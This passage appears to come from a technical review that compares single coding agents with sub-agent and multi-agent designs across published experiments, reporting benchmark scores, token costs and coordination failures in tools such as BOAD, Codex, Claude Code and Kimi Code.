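The ChainSWE researchers chose the roles of their two sub-agents themselves, and other roles might have worked better. In *BOAD*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a program to search for useful roles, then compared the resulting sub-agents with a single agent and with hand-designed sub-agents on the same model. Other researchers have compared single agents with sub-agents on smaller jobs, such as writing tests or reviewing a patch, and a few have tried to give both the same computing budget.

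### How BOAD finds its sub-agents

Xu and colleagues share Arora and colleagues' worry about long trajectories. They add that leftover search material can lead a model to rely on accidental patterns that don't hold in unfamiliar projects. They also doubt that people are good at dividing work for a model, because a sequence of roles that seems logical to a human can perform badly.

Testing every possible team of sub-agents would cost too much, since each test means trying to fix several bugs from start to finish. Xu and colleagues therefore treat the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler with a limited number of coins chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Here each candidate sub-agent is one machine, or "arm", and the search must divide its trials between candidates that have done well and candidates it has hardly tried.

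1. Claude 4 writes a starting set of candidates, each with instructions and a description that explains to an orchestrator when to call it. After a few warm-up runs, Claude 4 revises any description that led to wrong or missing calls.
2. At the start of each round, Claude 4 may add a new candidate. The chance of this falls as the set grows.
3. The program picks the three candidates with the highest scores, and Claude 4 writes a plan for an orchestrator that will use them.
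4. The team tries to fix 12 bugs, one from each project in SWE-bench Verified.
5. Claude 4 reads the trajectories and marks each sub-agent as helpful or unhelpful on each bug. These marks update the scores.

The score is an upper confidence bound,

m + √(2 ln t / n),

where m is the share of helpful marks, t is the number of the round and n is how often the search has chosen the candidate. The second term is a bonus for candidates with few trials. In round 20, a candidate chosen 15 times with m = 0.9 scores about 1.5, while one chosen twice with m = 0.4 scores about 2.1. The search would pick the second one, because two trials are too few to judge it.

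Xu and colleagues judge sub-agents by helpfulness because the number of bugs their teams fix can be misleading. A useless sub-agent can score well by often working alongside strong ones, and the orchestrator can lower a useful sub-agent's score by later spoiling the patch. The system resolved 20.0% of SWE-bench-Live when they chose two sub-agents by helpfulness, compared with 15.3% when they chose them by their teams' success rate.

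The search ran for 20 rounds over about 12 hours, and the calls to Claude cost about $19, or $0.96 per round. The final system uses the two sub-agents with the highest helpfulness. One turns the issue into a structured summary with symptoms, steps to reproduce the bug and conditions for success. The other explores the repository and reports the relevant files, functions and links between them. Neither changes code, so the orchestrator still writes and tests the patch. The system is closer to a single agent that delegates some of its reading than to several agents that share a bug fix equally.

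In a longer search of 100 rounds, Claude 4 marked these two sub-agents as helpful in 98% and 93% of cases. A sub-agent that reproduced bugs got 77%, one that fixed code 36%, and one that analysed tests 8%. Xu and colleagues explain that understanding the issue is useful whatever happens later, whereas a test analyser can help only once there is a patch to test. The scoring favours early steps, so the test analyser's low mark doesn't prove that testing is a bad job to delegate.

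### Results on Verified and Live

All four designs below used the SWE-agent scaffold and Seed-OSS-36B, an open model with 36 billion parameters that its developers had not tuned heavily for bug fixing.

| Design | Verified, 500 issues | Live, 300 issues |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 49.8% | 12.3% |
| Hand-designed sub-agents | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Sub-agents from an evolutionary search | 46.0% | 17.0% |
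| Sub-agents from BOAD | 53.2% | 20.0% |

The evolutionary search wrote a new team of three sub-agents in every round instead of recombining good ones. It cost more than twice as much per round and produced a system that did worse than the single agent on Verified.

On Live, BOAD resolved 60 issues (20.0%) and the single agent resolved 37. If the two results were independent samples, a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in a hundred comparisons. The 17-issue gap on Verified could easily be due to chance. Xu and colleagues also repeated the search with 6 practice bugs and with 24, instead of 12, and the resulting sub-agents resolved 21% and 19% of issues. The similar results from all three searches make it less likely that the 20% was luck.

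Xu and colleagues based the hand-designed team's four roles on MASAI and two other systems. One sub-agent located the fault, one reproduced it, one edited the code and one tested the change. This team resolved 12 fewer issues than the single agent on Verified and five more on Live, but both differences are too small to mean much. The comparison with BOAD is also somewhat unfair to human designers, because the hand-written instructions are only a few lines long, while BOAD's are detailed and were revised during warm-up.

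Team size may explain some of the difference. With one, two, three, four and five of BOAD's sub-agents, the system resolved 49, 60, 49, 50 and 41 Live issues respectively. The four-member BOAD team resolved only eight more issues than the four hand-designed sub-agents. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline in larger teams to communication overhead.

The peak at two is less certain than it looks. The search had used teams of three, and the results that favour two come from the same 300 Live issues that Xu and colleagues use to report the system's score. If they had kept three, BOAD would have resolved 49 issues, the same number as a single agent in another of their tests, where Claude 4 spent ten rounds improving the agent's prompt without adding sub-agents.

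This prompt-tuning test is the most useful control in the paper. Better instructions alone raised the single agent from 37 solved issues to 49, about half of BOAD's gain. BOAD solved about the same number, 50, when its orchestrator had only a general instruction to use the two sub-agents, and 60 when the orchestrator also had a plan written for them. The 11-issue lead over the tuned single agent is the best estimate of what delegation added to good instructions, but that difference could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues didn't test the closest alternative, a single agent that follows both sub-agents' reading instructions in its own context before editing.

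### Tokens, handoffs and other models

BOAD's sub-agent system used about as many tokens per issue as the single agent on Verified (0.93 million compared with 0.92 million) and 24% fewer on Live (1.13 million compared with 1.49 million). Extra computing during the run therefore can't explain its higher scores. Its longest prompt was also shorter, by 12% on Verified, at 30,500 tokens, and by 25% on Live, at 36,700. Prompt caching could still make the single agent cheaper on Verified, where the token totals were almost equal, but Xu and colleagues don't report costs with caching.

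Xu and colleagues also read trajectories in which only one of the two designs succeeded. The single agent often wrote very long patches that included new tests and changes unrelated to the bug, and these patches sometimes broke working features. When a fix required changes in several places, the single agent tended to miss one or edit unrelated code. The orchestrator wrote shorter patches and changed more of the necessary places, because a sub-agent had surveyed the repository first.

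In a minority of cases, the single agent succeeded and the orchestrator failed because a sub-agent had misread the issue or found only part of the code that needed changing, and the orchestrator accepted its report as fact. Bad handoffs also misled the larger model in Yang, Dong and colleagues' two-model experiment. Xu and colleagues suggest cheap checks, such as having two sub-agents locate the fault independently, but didn't test any.

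The sub-agents transferred only partly to another model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they raised the score on Live from 13.7% to 16.3%, which is eight more issues resolved. The single agent with that model had scored 17.7% on an earlier set of Live issues, so the choice of issues affected its score more than the sub-agents did. Xu and colleagues didn't try BOAD on a stronger model. Some models now resolve nearly all of Verified, so there is almost no room for improvement there.

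### Programming problems, unit tests and code review

Many short programming tasks fit easily into one context, so sub-agents can help only through better planning or checking. *Single-Agent versus Multi-Agent LLM Systems for Automated Programming* (Yu, Alégroth and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 133 problems from LeetCode, a website of small practice puzzles for programmers. The multi-agent system had a problem analyser, a solution designer, a code executor and a verifier. Over three repetitions, LeetCode accepted 98.50% of the single agent's solutions and 97.74% of the multi-agent system's, a difference of about one problem. The multi-agent system's code was 3.6% shorter and had slightly fewer branches, but took four times as long to produce. The experiment couldn't have found a large gain in correctness, because the single agent was already so close to 100%.

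In *An Empirical Comparison of Multi-Agent LLM Architectural Patterns*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Agha and Miqdad (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write unit tests, which check one small piece of a program. They gave it the code for 30 fairly complex LeetCode solutions. Each design attempted every task three times. In the sequential design, each agent passed its full output directly to the next, for example from a planner to a coder. In the hierarchical design, a supervisor gave jobs to an analyst and a writer and received their reports.

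| Design | Successful attempts out of 90 | Cost per task | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 73 (81.1%) | $0.083 | 35 seconds |
| Sequential agents | 83 (92.2%) | $0.089 | 42 seconds |
| Supervisor with sub-agents | 49 (54.4%) | $0.308 | 142 seconds |

The two divided designs had similar roles, so the large gap between them probably comes from how the agents communicated. Everything the analyst learned had to go through the supervisor to reach the writer, and Agha and Miqdad found this bottleneck in every failure of the hierarchical design that they analysed. The supervisor also had to describe the task again for each job, and the design used about 31,000 input tokens per task, while the others used 5,000 to 7,000. In 11 attempts, what Agha and Miqdad call a "delegation leak" damaged the hierarchical design's output. The other two designs can't have this fault because they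 don't involve delegation.

The sequential design's lead over the single agent is less secure. The lead is only ten attempts, and the 90 attempts cover only 30 tasks. Fifteen of the single agent's 17 failures were test sets in which some tests passed and others failed. The single agent also wrote more tests than either of the other designs, which gave it more chances to include a bad one. Agha and Miqdad didn't tune the prompts for each design, so a better supervisor prompt might have prevented some of the leaks.

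Code review seems well suited to specialists because a reviewer must look for many kinds of problem. Hydra Reviewer, an existing system, has 18 agents that each examine a patch for one kind, such as security or naming. Each agent writes, checks and cleans up a comment, and another model call combines the results. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) compared this system with a single prompt that merges all 18 sets of instructions. The comparison used GPT-4o-mini and 328 patches to Java code.

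The single prompt's comments were fully accurate more often than Hydra Reviewer's (55.8% compared with 48.6%) and requested a useful change more often (94.7% compared with 89.3%). The single prompt used 1,610 tokens per patch, while Hydra Reviewer used 47,222. When both systems had to improve the code in response to a human reviewer's comment, the single prompt left fewer problems in 14 of the 18 categories.

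Li and colleagues also compared two designs of their own, a single agent with six tools for finding problems and a group of agents that had one of those tools each and could pass control to one another. Of the group's comments, 74.9% were fully accurate, compared with 63.6% of the single agent's. But only 79.6% of the group's comments requested a useful change, compared with 97.8% for the single agent, and the group used 35,031 tokens per patch instead of 3,667.

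These results depend heavily on language models as judges. The judges' counts of problems in the revised code correlated only moderately (0.40 to 0.68) with those of two experienced programmers. Nobody ran tests on the revised code, and the designs produced revisions that were about equally similar to the human ones. The experiment is good evidence that 18 specialists can waste tokens, but it can't show which design would catch more of the faults that matter to a project.

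### A case where dividing the work won

*Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (Sánchez-Fernández, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026) found that two agents did much better than one at writing Python scripts that plan work in a factory or warehouse. The scripts had to use constraint programming, in which the programmer describes the possible decisions and the rules, and a solver searches for the best schedule. The one-agent and two-agent designs each had 54 attempts, three for each combination of six problems and three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro).

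In the divided design, the first agent had no tools. It wrote a mathematical description of the problem, the database queries for loading the data, and a plan for the script. The second agent received this material, looked up functions in the solver's documentation, and wrote the code. The single agent had the same documentation tools and did both jobs. A third design was a single model call with no tools.

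| Design | Scripts that worked as written | Tokens per attempt | Time per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model call | 8 of 54 (14.8%) | 12,000 | 142 seconds |
| Single agent | 18 of 54 (33.3%) | 440,000 | 258 seconds |
| Two agents | 32 of 54 (59.3%) | 730,000 | 370 seconds |

The two agents did best with all three models because they made fewer coding errors. The single agent's scripts crashed 29 times and the two agents' scripts 14 times. After the researchers corrected the coding errors without changing the mathematics, both agent designs had 42 working scripts. A common error was importing a function from the wrong part of the solver's library. Separating the jobs may have left the second agent freer to check such details, but the experiment doesn't show why it made fewer errors.

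The two-agent design used 66% more tokens, so the extra tokens might explain the gain. The first agent used only 1.7% of the total. The second agent used far more tokens than the single agent did for the whole job, probably in part because it carried the long description through every look-up.

From the results Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues report, we can estimate that running the single agent twice and keeping a working script whenever there was one would succeed on about 56% of tasks, using 880,000 tokens. Finding the working script would usually be easy, since nearly all the faulty ones crashed or returned no schedule. Two agents still do slightly better on this estimate, with 59% using 730,000 tokens. More computing therefore doesn't fully explain their advantage, although a gap of three percentage points across six problems is very small.

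The agents in this experiment, however, couldn't run their scripts, and the researchers judged each script on its first run. An ordinary coding agent could run its script, see an import error at once and correct it. Since both designs reached 42 working scripts after corrections, the ability to run the code might remove most of the difference between them.

### Giving both designs the same budget

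If a divided system makes more model calls than a single agent, it may score higher simply because it does more computing. Researchers can test this explanation by giving both designs the same budget, but the result depends on how they measure that budget.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, counted thinking tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning, and excluded prompts and final answers. They compared a single model call with five multi-agent designs, including a sequence of workers, a debate and a group of specialised roles. The tasks were non-coding questions that require several facts, such as a person's birthplace and then something about that place.

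Their theoretical argument concerns lost information. Let Y be the right answer, C the full context of a single agent, and M the messages that agents pass on after reading C. Because M comes entirely from C, a result called the data processing inequality gives

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In practical terms, a perfect reasoner with the full context could write the same messages itself and then give whatever answer the messages would have led to. It can never do worse than a reasoner that sees only the messages.

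Real models sometimes overlook or misread part of the context C, and the information they actually use may then be less useful than a well-written message. Tran and Kiela therefore predict that multi-agent designs will catch up when long or noisy context degrades the single agent's reasoning. The bug-fixing experiments with shortened contexts showed little sign of such degradation at the lengths tested.

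With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent answered 39.0% of questions correctly on average across four models and two sets of questions. Debate, the best multi-agent design, reached 38.0%. With only 100 tokens, debate led by 37.0% to 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela say that no design can reason usefully with so few. At every larger budget, the single agent was the best design or statistically indistinguishable from it. Tran and Kiela also found that Gemini's budget setting doesn't guarantee equal effort, because a single call's visible reasoning stopped well short of the limit, while several calls with the same total limit produced more.

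The argument applies only partly to coding agents. The theory assumes that the messages contain nothing new, but a coding sub-agent reads files and runs tests that the orchestrator has never seen. A single agent could collect the same information, but it may not. Thinking tokens are also a poor measure of a coding agent's cost, since most of the tokens it uses are input. The point that a handoff can lose information does apply, as in the pylint example.

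*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) describes how one agent can replace several by playing every role in a single conversation. The scaffold adds the instructions for each new role at the end, so the earlier text stays unchanged and can stay in the cache. If all the roles use the same model, see the same history and always choose the same output for a given input, the single conversation reproduces the multi-agent one exactly.

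The paper reports that this approach matched ordinary multi-agent workflows at a lower cost on tests that included HumanEval and MBPP, which both consist of short Python programming tasks. The real saving is smaller than the paper's cost formula suggests, because the formula counts cached text as free and includes no caching for separate agents.

The equivalence doesn't cover the sub-agents in BOAD or Codex, which deliberately see only part of the history. Moving all their roles into one conversation would change what the model reads and remove the restricted context that is supposed to help. A single conversation also can't reproduce a system that gives some jobs to a cheaper model, because different models can't share a cache. It would, however, be a good control for systems such as MASAI, since it would separate the effect of the roles from the effect of the separate contexts.

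*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang et al., 2026) compared one agent with six multi-agent systems, all using GPT-4.1, on ten benchmarks with three runs of each. The designs had the same tools and the same limits on each agent's steps, but could make different numbers of calls, so the study measured token use but did not equalise it. Only EvoAgent beat the single agent over all ten benchmarks, by 79.7% to 76.7%, and it used 27% more tokens. ChatEval used more than four times as many tokens as the single agent and scored slightly lower.

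The two coding benchmarks, again HumanEval and MBPP, were more favourable to multi-agent systems. On HumanEval, the single agent scored 85.0%. Four of the six multi-agent systems did better, with a debate system scoring highest at 94.7%, while EvoAgent scored 81.2% and AutoGen 61.1%. On MBPP, all six beat the single agent's 68.5%, by 3.7 to 7.6 percentage points. CAMEL and Jarvis beat the single agent on both benchmarks but averaged about a third of its tokens across all ten, so extra computing is not an obvious explanation for their gains. Both coding benchmarks use small, self-contained problems, though, and a second agent can assess a short function much more easily than a bug in a large repository.

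### Whether a stronger single agent leaves less to gain

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a fair test on realistic tasks. It compares a single agent with four multi-agent designs in 260 configurations, with matched computing budgets and the same tools and task prompts. Two of its six benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, involve software. The others cover web browsing, financial analysis, planning in a game and office work.

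Across all the tasks, the effect of dividing the work ranged from an 81% relative improvement in financial analysis to a 70% loss in game planning. Financial analysis splits into parts that agents can examine separately, while each step of a plan depends on the ones before it. Bug fixing has some of both, because agents can search different parts of a repository at the same time, but the patch depends on what they find and the test result depends on the patch.

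Kim and colleagues also found that dividing work among agents did more harm on tasks with many tools. They attribute this to splitting a fixed token budget, which leaves each agent fewer tokens for using the tools. By their measure, errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked independently with no one checking their results, compared with 4.4 when a central agent checked the work. BOAD's orchestrator could have made such checks but often accepted what it received.

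Their most practical finding is that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. The same-model experiments above are a rough test of this threshold on code.

| Task and divided design | Single agent | Divided design | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench-Live, hand-designed sub-agents | 12.3% | 14.0% | +1.7 |
| SWE-bench-Live, BOAD | 12.3% | 20.0% | +7.7 |
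| Scheduling scripts, two agents | 33.3% | 59.3% | +26.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, hand-designed sub-agents | 49.8% | 47.4% | −2.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified, BOAD | 49.8% | 53.2% | +3.4 |
| Unit tests, sequential agents | 81.1% | 92.2% | +11.1 |
| Unit tests, supervisor | 81.1% | 54.4% | −26.7 |
| LeetCode, four roles | 98.5% | 97.7% | −0.8 |

Every divided design did better where the single agent scored below 45%, though the first gain is only five issues. Above that level, some divided designs did better and others did worse, and the design matters more than the starting score. The MBPP results don't fit the threshold, since all six multi-agent systems improved on a single agent that already scored 68.5%. Most of these experiments let the divided design use more tokens, so they don't contradict a rule that Kim and colleagues found with equal budgets.

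The rule is also only a tendency. Kim and colleagues' statistical model explains about 37% of the variation in performance on held-out data. It is better at choosing between designs, and identifies the best one for 87% of held-out configurations. The 45% threshold comes from all six benchmarks together, so the right threshold for bug fixing alone could be quite different. None of these experiments provides a threshold for whole programs, where far more of the work can be split up.

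## Commercial coding agents tested with and without sub-agents

Several commercial coding agents can now decide when to divide a task among sub-agents. Users can turn this feature off without changing the model, so researchers can compare the same product with and without sub-agents. Tests published in 2026 made this comparison on tasks ranging from small bug fixes to complete web applications.

### How the products delegate

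Codex's main agent gives a sub-agent a written task, and the two work on the same files. Li and colleagues add that the main agent can continue working as soon as it has started the sub-agent, and the two can exchange messages as they work. A Codex sub-agent can also start its own sub-agents. In Claude Code, the main agent writes a short program that lists the tasks and specifies which can run in parallel and which must wait. Kimi Code's main agent fills in one template with different tasks, starts the whole batch and waits for every sub-agent to finish.

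These sub-agents have no speciality until the main agent writes their instructions. MASAI's Fixer, by contrast, had the same instructions and ran at the same point in the sequence on every issue. Users can also set up fixed roles in the commercial products. The company Quesma describes a Claude Code set-up made of four text files. One contains the main agent's instructions, which are to plan and delegate but not to edit anything. The others define a scout that only reads, an executor that edits and runs commands, and a verifier that reviews the work, each on a different model. The main agent's instructions include a warning that a sub-agent "cannot see this conversation, so give it a self-contained brief".

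A sub-agent with a fixed role can be held to limits that a general-purpose helper is only asked to follow in its job description. For example, a scout without editing tools can't overwrite another agent's work. But the user has to guess which roles a task will need, whereas the main agent can create a general-purpose helper when it discovers a new job. The tests below all used general-purpose helpers, although one restricted the stage of work at which the main agent could use them.

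### Three products on 354 tasks

In Li and colleagues' study, Codex ran on GPT-5.4, Claude Code on Claude Opus 5 and Kimi Code on Kimi K3. Each product attempted 354 tasks twice, once with sub-agents available and once without, under the same prompt and time limit. The 2,124 runs cost $20,780. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, NL2Repo, ProgramBench, RepoZero and LoopsBench. In RepoZero, the agent translates Python packages into JavaScript or C code into Rust, and in LoopsBench it works through a long series of dependent changes.

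In each cell below, the first figure is without sub-agents and the second is with them. No product solved a ProgramBench task completely.

| Benchmark | Measure | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks | Tasks solved | 71.0% → 71.0% | 83.0% → 59.0% | 77.0% → 59.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Tests passed | 89.6% → 89.0% | 90.6% → 78.7% | 93.4% → 78.1% |
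| RepoZero, 150 tasks | Tasks solved | 40.0% → 40.7% | 42.7% → 26.7% | 37.3% → 38.7% |
| RepoZero | Tests passed | 71.2% → 70.9% | 64.9% → 41.5% | 66.7% → 65.5% |
| NL2Repo, 26 tasks | Tasks solved | 34.6% → 57.7% | 57.7% → 65.4% | 57.7% → 46.2% |
| NL2Repo | Tests passed | 86.2% → 88.8% | 88.4% → 92.2% | 87.9% → 81.3% |
| ProgramBench, 50 tasks | Tests passed | 53.5% → 58.3% | 1.8% → 0.5% | 1.5% → 1.7% |
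| LoopsBench, 28 tasks | Tasks solved | 21.4% → 25.0% | 7.1% → 21.4% | 25.0% → 25.0% |
| LoopsBench | Tests passed | 52.1% → 58.1% | 45.8% → 48.7% | 62.5% → 66.6% |

With sub-agents, Codex solved eight more tasks overall, six of them in NL2Repo, while Claude Code solved 42 fewer and Kimi Code 19 fewer. Both losses are statistically significant, but Codex's gain is not.

Li and colleagues found that sub-agents did better on benchmarks that require more code. Averaged over the three products, sub-agents lowered the share of tests passed by 8.3 percentage points on RepoZero and raised it by 4.3 points on LoopsBench. But Claude Code accounts for nearly all of the RepoZero loss, and ProgramBench contributes little to the trend because Claude Code and Kimi Code passed under 2% of its tests with or without sub-agents. Their ProgramBench runs averaged 39 to 40 minutes, and the seqtk run described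 earlier had a 40-minute limit, so most of these runs probably ran out of time. The LoopsBench result is more convincing because all three products passed more tests with sub-agents, but it comes from only 28 tasks.

Chance also affects which tasks a product solves. Codex solved 71 SWE-bench tasks with sub-agents and 71 without, but nine tasks in each set were not in the other. Li and colleagues take such differences as a sign that sub-agents extend what an agent can do. However, they ran each setting only once, and a second run without sub-agents would probably also solve some tasks that the first one missed.

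Sub-agents multiplied token use by 1.41 for Claude Code, about 2.4 for Kimi Code and 3.31 for Codex. Codex used 24.1 million tokens per solved task with sub-agents and 7.7 million without. On the hardest LoopsBench tasks, Claude Code created an average of 134 sub-agents per task and Kimi Code created 67. Codex's peak number of simultaneous sub-agents averaged no more than three in any group of tasks.

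### How parallel runs failed

Li and colleagues compared each run that allowed sub-agents with the same product's run without them. They found 804 coordination problems across 650 of the 1,062 runs.

| Problem | Share of problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared files and merging | 33.2% | A Codex sub-agent replaced the main agent's working file with one that used a different layout |
| Managing sub-agents once they start | 29.0% | Claude Code's main agent had finished a translation but waited for a sub-agent until time ran out |
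| Dividing the work | 28.5% | Kimi Code had 17 sub-agents investigate a log-highlighting program but none write it, and passed none of 785 tests |
| Passing on information | 9.3% | One Kimi Code sub-agent wrote a function that returns a number, while another wrote tests that expect text |

Agents writing to the same or related files at the same time made up 62.9% of Codex's problems. Claude Code more often started too many sub-agents or gave them too much to do, leaving too little time for the essential work.

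Poor handoffs, the main drawback people expect from sub-agents, accounted for only 32 of the 804 problems, or 4%. These were incomplete job descriptions, missing agreements about how parts should fit together, and reports that left out information or ran too long. This may be an undercount, because a detail that no agent passed on is harder to spot in a log than an overwritten file.

The time limit probably explains many of the other problems. In 282 cases, or 35%, the agent either used up its time on too many sub-agents or stopped some before they had finished. Many of those sub-agents might have finished with more time, though at a higher cost, so the study may understate what Claude Code and Kimi Code can do without a deadline. Some problems did little harm. For example, after the Codex sub-agent replaced the main agent's file, the main agent reconciled the two versions and the program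 passed its test.

### When parallel work helped

Li and colleagues also examined 131 pairs of runs in which the run with sub-agents scored higher or finished much faster without losing quality. One pair came from justext, a library for extracting text. Eight Kimi Code sub-agents handled supporting files and checks while the main agent wrote the central algorithm. Both runs passed all the tests, but the run with sub-agents took 468 seconds, compared with 734 for the run without them.

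Separate attempts at the same problem also helped. Codex's main agent and a sub-agent each rebuilt a game environment called Halite, and the main agent combined the sub-agent's map code with its own handling of messages. The combined program passed 292 of 391 tests, while Codex without sub-agents produced a program that didn't build. In a set of security exercises, a Codex sub-agent found a mathematical condition that the main agent used to correct its attack on a digital signature.

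In all these cases, the main agent received the results in time to use them. The examples show how sub-agents can help, but not how often, because Li and colleagues chose pairs in which the parallel run had done better. Luck may explain some of the differences, such as Codex's failed build.

### A team or more reasoning

Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compares two ways of spending more money on a coding task, adding agents and having one agent think for longer. Many models have a reasoning-effort setting, which affects how much the model reasons before it acts. GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 built 50 web applications from written specifications, alone and in teams, at medium and maximum effort. A team's lead agent could run up to five sub-agents at once and was instructed to split the work into independent parts, delegate each one, then join and check the results. Browser agents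 tested each application by clicking through it, and the score is the average share of tests passed.

| Model and effort | Single agent | Team | Difference in points, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6%, $1.22, 12.4 min | 84.9%, $3.07, 11.9 min | +7.3 (+2.3 to +12.4) |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0%, $4.82, 38.4 min | 90.4%, $8.54, 27.6 min | +1.4 (−1.7 to +4.5) |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5%, $4.08, 20.3 min | 91.2%, $9.10, 26.6 min | −0.3 (−3.2 to +2.5) |
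| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8%, $23.77, 74.7 min | 93.2%, $122, 174.1 min | +3.4 (−1.4 to +8.3) |

Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents. Only Sol's gain at medium effort is statistically significant (p = 0.005), even after correction for four comparisons. Sol at medium effort also had the lowest single-agent score. Each set-up ran only once per application. All the tasks were web applications, so results could differ for other kinds of work.

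Raising Sol's effort from medium to maximum added 11.4 points to its score, compared with 7.3 points from adding a team at medium effort. The cost per point was similar, at about $0.32 for maximum effort and $0.25 for the team, but the team finished in 12 minutes while the single agent at maximum effort took 38. A team could therefore suit users who would accept a lower score to get a faster result.

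Neither a team nor extra effort made a significant difference for Opus. A single Opus agent at medium effort scored 91.5%, higher than any Sol set-up, and at $4.08 it cost less than either of Sol's maximum-effort set-ups. For anyone willing to spend about $4 per application, switching from Sol to Opus was a better choice than adding a team.

Vals AI attributes most of the extra cost to cached input, because every sub-agent keeps resending the specification and its own work so far. At maximum effort, Opus's sub-agents read a median of 224 million cached tokens per application and the lead read another 17 million, compared with 55 million for the single agent. In the earlier worked example, dividing the task reduced cached input because the sub-agents shared a nearly fixed amount of work. Vals AI's teams must have done far more work than the single agents, which outweighed any saving from shorter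 conversations.

Most of the tokens are cached input, but its share of the Opus bill is less certain. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, puts the price at $0.20 per million cached tokens. At that price, the team's cached input would cost about $48 and the single agent's $11. The $37 difference is about 38% of the $98 gap between their average bills. This estimate is rough because it combines median token counts with average costs, but it suggests that new input and output also added a lot to the cost.

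### Which stage to delegate

Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, tested which parts of a job are worth delegating. They built a simple scaffold and ran it on all 200 ProgramBench tasks, mostly with GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort and three runs per set-up. The plain prompt let the lead agent decide what to delegate. A longer prompt specified three stages: exploring the program and making a plan, writing the code, and looking for faults. In the table, the reward is a score from 0 to 1 based on the hidden tests. Every lead waited for its sub-agents to finish unless marked otherwise.

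| Set-up with a Sol lead | Reward | Cost per task | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, plain prompt | 0.521 | $0.24 | 1.9 min |
| Single agent, three-stage prompt | 0.577 | $0.38 | 2.5 min |
| Sol team, plain prompt | 0.618 | $1.28 | 6.5 min |
| Sol team, plain prompt, lead keeps working | 0.559 | $0.91 | 2.6 min |
| Sol team, delegates all three stages | 0.631 | $2.29 | 9.5 min |
| Sol team, delegates planning only | 0.634 | $1.12 | 4.7 min |
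| Cheaper Luna sub-agents, planning only | 0.601 | $0.40 | 3.7 min |
| Cheaper Luna sub-agents, coding only | 0.564 | $0.43 | 3.5 min |

Sol teams scored higher than single agents with the same kind of prompt, typically at three to seven times the cost. But the three-stage prompt alone gave the single agent 58% of the plain team's gain for an extra 14 cents. For the weaker GPT models Terra and Luna, it gave 56% and 61%. The prompted single agent also beat the plain Sol team whose lead kept working, at less than half the cost. Better instructions had also produced about half of BOAD's gain. The prompt did not help Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.51 without it and 0.49 with it.

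The single agents may have stopped too early. With the plain prompt, Sol made only 19 tool calls per task and finished in under two minutes. Samway and colleagues didn't try a higher reasoning effort or repeated attempts by a single agent at the team's price, so their results can't show whether the team structure helped or Sol needed to investigate the program for longer.

On ProgramBench, delegating only the planning worked as well as delegating everything, at about half the cost. The agent can't read the original code, so it helps to have several sub-agents test different features at once. The lead then writes all the code itself, so there is no need to combine parts written by different agents. On Commit0-Lite, where the agent gets a library's file layout and tests from the start, delegating the coding generally worked best. However, the benchmark has only 16 tasks, and Sol had already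 solved most of them.

Cheap sub-agents were useful for planning. A Sol lead with Luna as the planner scored 2.4 points higher than the prompted single agent and cost only two cents more. When Luna wrote code instead, the team scored below the single agent. The lead also needed to be strong, because a Terra lead with Luna sub-agents did worse than Sol alone.

In a single run, a team with 16 Luna planners came within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team and cost 70% less. Judging by the figures, this all-Sol team delegated all three stages, which Samway and colleagues had already found wasteful. Compared with an all-Sol team that delegated only planning, the saving would be closer to 40%.

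Some models gained little from sub-agents. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely delegated with the plain prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 delegated readily, but its teams cost roughly twice as much as a single agent and did no better. In a smaller test on 30 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 5.9 points with sub-agents at 2.3 times the cost. Letting sub-agents message one another didn't help any of the GPT teams, and it lowered the all-Luna team's score by 7.1 points.

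### Dividing a program by its dependencies

The main agent usually decides how to split up the code, and a poor split can leave sub-agents writing parts that don't fit together. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, calculate the split from the links between files. For a split P, their system, Co-Coder, tries to minimise

T(P) = W(P) + αC(P).

W is the time taken by the longest chain of jobs that must run in sequence. C measures how strongly files given to different agents depend on each other, and α sets the weight given to C. Using one agent per file would keep W low but make C high, while using a single agent would make C zero but W as large as possible. Co-Coder searches for a compromise between these extremes.

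1. A model reads the specification and outlines the files, listing what each one defines and imports from the others.
2. Co-Coder gives each file that many others rely on to an agent of its own. It gives all the files that import from many others to one agent, which brings the program together.
3. It groups the remaining files so that closely linked ones go to the same agent, then separates out files that can safely be written in parallel.
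4. An agent starts a file as soon as the files it depends on are ready. A lead agent then runs the tests and sends each failure back to the agent that wrote the faulty file.

Yang and colleagues tested this on 28 Python projects with GPT-5 mini. The projects in DevEval average 243 lines and those in CodeProjectEval 2,371.

| Design | DevEval, 10 projects | CodeProjectEval, 18 projects |
|---|---|---|
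| Single agent | 56.8%, $0.25, 800 s | 20.1%, $1.03, 2,756 s |
| One agent per file | 57.7%, $0.36, 806 s | 23.3%, $1.65, 1,771 s |
| Claude Code with agent teams | 54.1%, $0.23, 536 s | 16.3%, $0.38, 680 s |
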